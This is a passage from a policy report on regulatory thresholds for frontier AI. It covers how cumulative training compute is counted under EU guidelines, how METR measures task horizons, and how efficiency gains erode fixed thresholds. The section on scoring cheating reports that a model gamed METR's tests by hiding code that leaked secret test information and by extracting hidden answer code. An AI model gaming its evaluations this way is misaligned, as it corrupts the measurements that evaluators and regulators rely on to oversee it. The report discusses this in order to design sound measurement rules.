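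Erben and colleagues would instead require both estimates and average them. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, but the annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower. If the parameter method gives 0.72 × 10²⁵ and the hardware method gives 1.44 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10²⁵, which is below it. A rule that requires two estimates must therefore specify how to combine them.

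### What counts toward cumulative compute

Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusionary-by-default". They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The developer can leave out any other computation.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers checking the 10²⁵ threshold should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. For models below the systemic-risk class, they should count only compute that directly updates parameters, so a provider may need one total for the 10²³ threshold and a larger one for 10²⁵.

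| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, including the attempts a model generates for its own training | Counts, as compute that contributes to capability |
| Generating synthetic data | Does not count if the data could also train other models | Counts, including samples the developer throws away, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
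| Merging separately trained models | A shared base counts once, and the further training of each model is added | Training of all the combined parameters counts |
| Building one mixture-of-experts model from several finished models | Only the largest total among them counts | Training of all the combined parameters counts |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model | Only operations with active parameters count | Operations actually performed count |
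| Discarded runs and exploratory experiments | Do not count | Do not count |

For reinforcement learning, the measure should include the compute used to generate attempts as well as the compute used to update the model. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. A rule that counted only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a language model writes many solutions to a problem and learns from the best ones.

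Until recently, developers could count only pre-training compute and still get close to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total.

Both sets of rules exclude discarded runs, although a laboratory may spend heavily on them. The reasoning is that a failed experiment teaches the researchers something but adds nothing to the final model's parameters. The distinction is less clear for data. Under the guidelines, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10. If the experiment fails and the developer discards all its results, none of the compute counts.

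The table also shows a large difference for combined models. If a developer trained ten models separately with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combined them into one mixture-of-experts model, the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP under the guidelines but 10²⁵ under the approach of Erben and colleagues. They argue that such a combination mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They admit that developers could hide compute this way and would change the rule if that happened.

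### A case where the rule decides

Synthetic data produces the clearest conflict between the two approaches. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of these tokens are text from another model, which has 200 billion parameters. That model wrote four trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best quarter. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter because there is nothing to update, so generating the data took:

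2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Under the guidelines, the total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose excluding the compute used to generate the synthetic text, because the text could train other models too. The total would then stay at 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the presumption would not apply. If the developer published the text, the total under the guidelines would also fall to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without any change to the model.

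The Commission's rule is closer to the law, because Recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't want companies that make their own data to fare worse than companies that buy it. The guidelines don't fully resolve this problem, because a company that buys private synthetic data would need the seller to say how much compute went into it.

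DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be a borderline case. The parameter method puts its pre-training compute 3% below the EU's threshold, and an attention correction as large as Llama's would put it over. Post-training adds more compute. *DeepSeek-V4* says that DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce what the experts had learned.

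If all of this took 20% of the total, as in DeepSeek-R1, the model would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that share is only an assumption for the newer model. But the guidelines exempt the training of teacher models used in distillation, and the experts appear to be such teachers. The provider might then have to count only the final distillation step and any other training of the single model. Together these would need to reach about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to bring the total to the threshold.

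Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. This saves paperwork for a model well below the threshold, but a model whose reported compute is 3% below it could exceed the threshold once the omitted operations are counted.

### Who did the training

Under the guidelines, if the original provider continues to train a model, the new compute counts toward the model's total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B.

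If the developer of an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify the Commission. If another company downloads the original model and adds the same amount, the addition is 22% of the original compute, so under the one-third test the company doesn't become a provider. The test protects small companies that adapt large models, but it means that two models with the same training can have a different legal status.

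When the original figure is secret and the second company cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### When the figure is known

The European Commission says a provider should estimate its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the two-week notification period starts then. If it is below, the provider must track its compute while it continues to develop the model. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

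Erben and colleagues looked at how certain a developer can be about training compute at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, the developer is planning its data centres and has only a rough idea of the model. Two to six weeks before, small trial runs give better estimates. In the last two weeks or less, it fixes the design and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues propose notification at this last stage, but their study's summary places the first notification three to four weeks before training. Either way, the regulator would learn of the model before training starts, and training typically lasts two to six months.

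No model exists to test before training, so Erben and colleagues propose that developers send a fuller report after training and another when the model is final. The timing also affects the provider's right to contest the classification. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results as evidence, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

This sequence assumes a single large run with a beginning and an end. Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating one model with no clear end point. Suppose a provider releases a model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 5 × 10²³ every month. The model passes 10²⁵ in the fifth month. If the provider planned a year of such updates from the start, it could foresee passing the threshold and would have to notify the Commission before pre-training. If it decides on each update separately, it may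 find out that the model will pass the threshold only when the model has been in use for months.

For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should begin when a provider commits to a training plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period. The law would have to specify that period, and a provider could still say that it had no long-term plan. The guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of one model, so an update doesn't reset the compute count. If the provider builds a new model from the old parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the new model's total. This goes somewhat further than recital 111, which describes the relevant activities as those before deployment.

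Cumulative training compute can only rise, so a model that its provider updates for long enough will cross any fixed threshold, even if it has fallen well behind the leading models by then. In the EU, the provider could then try to rebut the presumption.

### What outsiders can see

Few developers publish their training compute, and the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 do not appear to have done so. The parameter method is of little use to outsiders because it requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, which companies usually treat as trade secrets. Epoch AI keeps a dataset of notable models, but its counts above each compute threshold include only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so they cover only some of the models a regulator would have to deal with.

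Compute is better documented for companies than for individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. The developers use that capacity for research, training and inference, so the estimates do not show how much compute went into any one model.

An outsider who knows the size of a cluster can use the hardware method to estimate training compute, but the result depends heavily on assumptions. If a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 H100s in a 16-bit format, at 20% utilisation, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation, the same run would total about 9.3 × 10²⁶. Both figures are above the American threshold, but if the lower-utilisation run lasted 30 days, its total would fall below the threshold, at 5 × 10²⁵.

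Providers of general-purpose models must document the compute and training time they used and give this information to the AI Office on request. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures developers declare.

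## How to measure task horizon for a legal threshold

A tester with access to the model can measure task horizon without the developer's records, but the test takes far more work than estimating training compute from the number of parameters and tokens. Several steps in METR's procedure involve choices that change the result, and a law would have to specify how to make each one.

### From tasks to a horizon

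For most of 2026, METR's published horizons came from Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January to replace the original study's 170. Sixty-six of the tasks take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password from a list of four. Another 157 cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. The last five are research engineering problems rated at eight hours each. A program scores every task, so the suite leaves out work whose quality a person has to judge.

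METR pays skilled professionals to do the longer tasks in the same computing environment the models use, with bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

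The testers then give the model a scaffold, adjust it on a separate set of practice tasks, and run it on the suite. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its results, the model makes six independent attempts at each task, within limits on time and tokens. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. On the eight-hour research problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

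METR fits a curve to the success rates:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and b are the ones that best fit the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a success rate of one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is one halving below the horizon, and the formula gives a success rate of 65%. An eight-hour task is three doublings above it, and the success rate is 14%. For a success rate of 80%, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. The task must therefore be 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon:

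80% horizon = 60 / 2^2.31 ≈ 12 minutes

A steeper slope of 0.9 would lower the 80% horizon to about 21 minutes and leave the 50% horizon at an hour. METR (2026) writes the same formula with natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 becomes about 0.87. A rule that mentions the slope therefore also has to state the base of the logarithm.

Some tasks are variations on one another, such as making a small crossword and a larger one. METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine crossword tasks count as much as three unrelated ones. To see how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, METR draws thousands of random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each one. The middle 95% of the resulting horizon estimates form the confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models of late 2025,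 has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the 1.1 suite, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time.

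### What a statute would have to fix

A statute would have to specify a number of hours, a success rate and a task suite. It would also have to specify which people set the human times, which scaffold and inference budget to use, how to calculate the horizon and how to treat cheating.

The 80% horizon has a practical advantage over the 50% horizon because it is shorter, and METR has more tasks at shorter lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, near the end of the suite, where there are few tasks. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, and METR has many tasks around that length. But the 80% horizon depends more on the shape of the curve. METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models. These raised 80% horizons by up to 100% and lowered 50% horizons by up to 35%.

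Legislators might prefer a much higher success rate, because nobody would rely on a worker who fails one time in five. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Revising the test suite can change a model's legal status even when the model stays the same. When METR moved to the 1.1 suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. A law with a three-hour trigger would therefore have covered GPT-5 in January 2026 but not in December 2025. It would be difficult to keep the threshold steady by testing older models on both suites and rescaling it by the difference, because the horizon of one version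 of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose, and no single conversion factor fits both.

A statute would also have to define the skilled human. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. METR designs the tasks in its suite to need little background knowledge, which should make the gap smaller there, but the reference person is still closer to a new freelancer than to an experienced employee.

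Errors in the human times bias the horizon in both directions. METR ignores failed human attempts, partly because people often gave up for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in an outside re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that accounting for failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. However, the longest tasks in any noisy set are likely to include overestimates. METR found that about a fifth of individual attempts differ from a task's underlying length by more than a factor of three. Correcting for such errors might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. The two biases are similar in size, and nobody has yet shown which is larger.

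The difficulty of a task for a model also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. This makes 10 or 20 minutes a poor choice for a legal threshold. Above 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to what METR assumes.

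In METR's data, the scaffold affects the measured horizon less than the task suite does, but enough to decide a close case. METR ran five models on the original tasks with its own software, Vivaria, and with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3 had 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Much of the difference is random variation, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. A rule could require the tester to try several named scaffolds, including the one in the developer's own product, and to use the best result. It would also need to set a minimum amount of elicitation, because this can vary widely between models. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of two models and very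 little on the others.

The statute could base the inference budget on the cost of human work. More than 80% of the successful runs in the original study cost less than a tenth of what an expert would earn for the same task, at $143.61 an hour. For an eight-hour task, a tenth of that pay is about $115. A cost limit would mean the same for every developer, whereas a token limit would favour models that reason briefly. However, a cost limit would allow a model more attempts or longer reasoning whenever its developer cut prices.

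### The calculation

Even with the same tasks, human times and test runs, the measured horizon depends on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had penalized steep slopes and made every curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the 50% horizon of strong models. The correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%, so a model listed at 19 hours could have dropped to about 15. If the legal trigger had been 16 hours, its developer would have spent months under duties that the corrected figure did not justify.

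METR also recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under other assumptions, most of which lowered it:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

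The model in the second row did better than Opus 4.6 on short tasks and equally well on long ones, yet its horizon is three hours shorter. The formula predicts almost perfect success on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes on them flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. This is awkward for a regulator, because a developer could lower its model's horizon by fixing those mistakes. METR found that a single slope for all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. A fixed slope would also stop failures on easy tasks from flattening one model's curve, so it seems the better choice for a legal test.

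METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon is lower on the private tasks mostly because the model did especially well on a few of the published research engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR considers the scores legitimate. But the suite has so few long tasks that four or five results can move the horizon by hours.

METR stresses that the corrections for human times are very uncertain. Most of the alternatives it tried gave horizons inside its published confidence intervals, but if a statute uses the central estimate, a change within the interval could still move a model across the threshold. To make the result predictable, the law would have to specify versions of both the code and the task suite, and whether a later correction changes the status of models already classified.

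### How to score cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced a larger discrepancy than any of these. The model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

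METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the attempts instead, the estimate is 71 hours and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

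All three ways of scoring a cheating attempt have a defect for legal purposes. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures the wrong skill, though the ability to exploit a flaw in a test environment is also a concern. Discarding it removes evidence where the suite has the least. The best remedy would be to repair the task and run the model again, allowing enough time for several rounds. Even then, the tester has to recognise cheating, and METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

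METR still judged, based on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but a numerical trigger is meant to keep a developer's duties from depending on such judgements.

### A 16-hour trigger

Suppose a law covered every model with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

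The law would have to say which part of the interval counts. It could use the central estimate, or it could require the lower end to reach 16 hours, so that the regulator is nearly certain the model's horizon is that long. A more cautious legislature could include any model for which the upper end of the interval reaches 16 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon and 95% interval, in hours | Central estimate counts | Lower end counts | Upper end counts |
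|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 (2.8 to 12.2) | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 (5 to 40) | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 (13 to 11,400) | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 (8.5 to 55) | Inside | Outside | Inside |

If the law uses the lower end of the interval, it covers none of these models. A model whose interval had the same proportions as Mythos Preview's would need an estimate of about 30 hours for its lower end to reach 16 hours, and the suite runs out of tasks at that length. If the law uses the upper end, it would cover a model with an interval of those proportions at an estimate of only about 4.7 hours.

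The choice also affects whether developers want a precise test. If the lower end counts, a developer benefits from a vague measurement and has no reason to help improve it. The developer of a borderline model would gain from a more precise test if the upper end counted, and might pay for one. This is a reason to use the upper end, at least if the duty is only to notify the regulator or allow further testing. A legislature would find it harder to justify requiring an expensive audit of a model that probably falls short of the threshold.

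A lower threshold makes it easier to classify models reliably. If the threshold were one hour, the entire intervals for o3 (74 to 201 minutes), GPT-5 (117 to 480 minutes) and Opus 4.5 would be above it, and those for the 2023 versions of GPT-4 would be well below it. Most of the changes described above would not alter these classifications. But o3 dates from April 2025, and a law that covers every model as capable as o3 would include many that are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Task horizon is already precise enough to trigger a light duty at a low threshold, but not yet to separate the most capable models from those just behind them, which most frontier AI laws try to do.

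A statute could avoid setting a threshold in hours by naming a reference model and covering any model that does at least as well on the same suite. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, so the errors partly cancel out when two models are compared, and METR notes that such comparisons are somewhat more precise than single values. The rule would be relative, like the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. However, the regulator would need lasting access to the reference model, and METR could not retest some older models on the 1.1 suite because their developers had withdrawn them.

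### Who could carry out the test

A full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should take only about a day, but the software breaks down, some tasks need repair, and several people review every run that looks like cheating. A developer required to wait for the result before release could plan for this delay. Building the task suite takes much longer. Of the 31 tasks in the 1.1 suite that take humans eight hours or more, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

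If a regulator wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours, each completed by three people, the successful attempts alone would take 3,600 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study. At $143.61 an hour, they would cost about $517,000. People often fail at long tasks more than half the time, so the total could easily pass $1 million. A government could afford this, but it might have more trouble finding specialists who can each spare a full working week, and it would need to find them again once models could complete most of the tasks.

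METR has since extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. That is longer than any task in the 1.1 suite, so a statute tied to that suite would have needed revision within a year.

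Scores on open-ended tasks depend on who does the grading, a problem that automatic scoring avoids. In one of the new tests, METR's researchers scored evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade repairs to METR's software, the grades of different maintainers correlated at 88% to 91%, but those of different contractors correlated at only 50% to 60%. A legal test that included such tasks would need qualified graders and a procedure for settling disagreements between them.

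A law would also need results for every model it might cover, and METR does not promise to provide them. In the summer of 2026, its tracker had no task horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities with five separate tasks over ten business days of access. METR intended the evaluation to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, not to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

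METR evaluates models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR reports that the review did not alter its conclusions, but warns the public not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight. A body that measures task horizon for a regulator would need a legal right to test the model, which the EU's AI Office has, and a legal right to report what it finds.

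Other groups can check METR's calculations because it publishes its analysis code and data, which outsiders such as ErnestScribbler have used to recalculate the horizons. Repeating the tests is harder, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The UK AI Security Institute has its own testing software, Inspect, and the cyber horizon from the hacking contest of March 2025 did not depend on METR's tasks. But qualified staff are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR itself has struggled to hire enough researchers and worries about how few people can evaluate these systems independently.

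If a second body wrote its own private suite, its results might not be comparable with the first body's. The January 2026 revision suggests that two suites can give the same model quite different horizons, even when they share most of their tasks. If the law allowed several testers, they would therefore have to use the same tasks, and each additional organisation with access to those tasks would make a leak more likely.

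## What algorithmic efficiency, post-training and inference do to each threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so the models just above a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. A task-horizon threshold is based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, so it corresponds to a more stable level of capability, but the leading models soon pass any fixed number of hours. Legislators have to decide whether the law should cover models above a fixed level of capability or models within a fixed distance of the leaders.

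### How fast the compute for a fixed ability falls

Researchers usually express gains in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. At a factor of 3, a developer next year can match this year's model with a third of the compute.

The figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI on the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, and a study of prices for open models found about 3. By all three estimates, the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months.

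Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of about 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

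e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Small changes in k have a large effect on the yearly factor because k is in the exponent. The factor is 4 with the value from the Llama 2 family (0.20) and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). Across the three families, the uncertainty range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and measured how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each score level fell. The median across the levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60.

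The median is safer to use than the average. Each level depends on two to eight models, and one level implies a yearly factor of about 30,000, which pulls up the average. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

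Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews all of this work and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they cover different years and different stages of training. The 2024 paper covered only pre-training, whereas the later studies include some of the gains from post-training. The older figure is also less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because it assumes that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

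The studies also differ in what they measure. Scher measures catch-up, meaning how soon other developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Their job is easier than the leader's was because they know the ability is achievable, can often read about the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. Frontier progress is the extra ability that leaders would gain from better methods if their compute stayed the same. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute.

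Catch-up is more relevant to regulators because it determines how soon a developer below a compute threshold can match a model above it. It is also harder to measure, because comparing two models can give implausible rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of about 244 million over a year.

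The practical disagreement may be smaller than the range suggests. The critic who challenged Scher's method predicted that a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, a developer would need only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach nearly the same score. The model itself used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 times as much, which is close to Scher's median. However, the critic also thought that benchmark scores exaggerate the real gain, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

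Some methods also help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, a modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued up to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would need more than 20,000 times less.

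The largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the last figure is a long extrapolation. But if the pattern holds, part of what looks like progress in methods comes from larger training runs. Efficiency gains would then slow if training runs stopped growing, and a developer with little compute would benefit less than the yearly factors imply.

### What this does to a compute threshold

Suppose training a model with a certain ability initially takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. The table shows how quickly this requirement falls if the yearly factor stays constant.

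| Yearly factor | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

If algorithmic efficiency improved 16-fold a year, matching a model trained at the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would, after two years, take less than the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. If efficiency improved threefold a year, it would still take well over 10²³ FLOP, but only a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold.

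The drift also works in the other direction. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise capability at constant compute by about 0.3 units a year. They also fitted a formula that converts their capability score into the task horizons measured by Kwa and colleagues:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.3 in C multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.3), which is about 3. A model trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore have about three times the task horizon of a model trained with the same amount a year earlier. The lowest and highest estimates of the yearly increase in C give multipliers of 1.4 and 6. The formula predicts horizons fairly well for the models in the data, but it is a statistical fit and could fail for new kinds of model.

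*The Closing Window* (2026) draws two conclusions from this drift. If developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the threshold has to come down. If the compute required keeps falling, such training will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. A good card can perform roughly 10²⁰ FLOP in a month. If the requirement falls by a factor of 6 a year, a card could train an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today in about six and a half years, but only if the trend holds across five orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested whether it does, and the evidence on scale gives some reason to doubt it.

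### More models above a fixed line

Although any given ability takes less training compute over time, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models therefore comes to cover many.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how large the crowd will be. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that goes into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts of the total number of models, with 90% intervals:

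| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027, which is close to the median here. Erben and colleagues were much less certain. Their projections for models above 10²⁵ at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007.

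Early counts fitted Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI knew of 24 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025. That pace would have produced about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the median forecast. Only two models had passed 10²⁶ by April, compared with a forecast of seven by December. The figures for 2026 are harder to test because any public count is only a minimum.

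The forecasts have the same weakness. Kumar and Manning relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which omits many less prominent ones, so they expect their medians to be too low. But the count also includes models available only in China, which EU law does not cover, and image and video generators, which may not fall under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The number of models captured each year is steadier if the threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date, with wide 90% intervals of roughly 6 to 35. When they applied the method to past years, it gave a median of 9 for each year from 2021 to 2023, while the actual numbers were 19, 16 and 11.

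### Gains that add little counted compute

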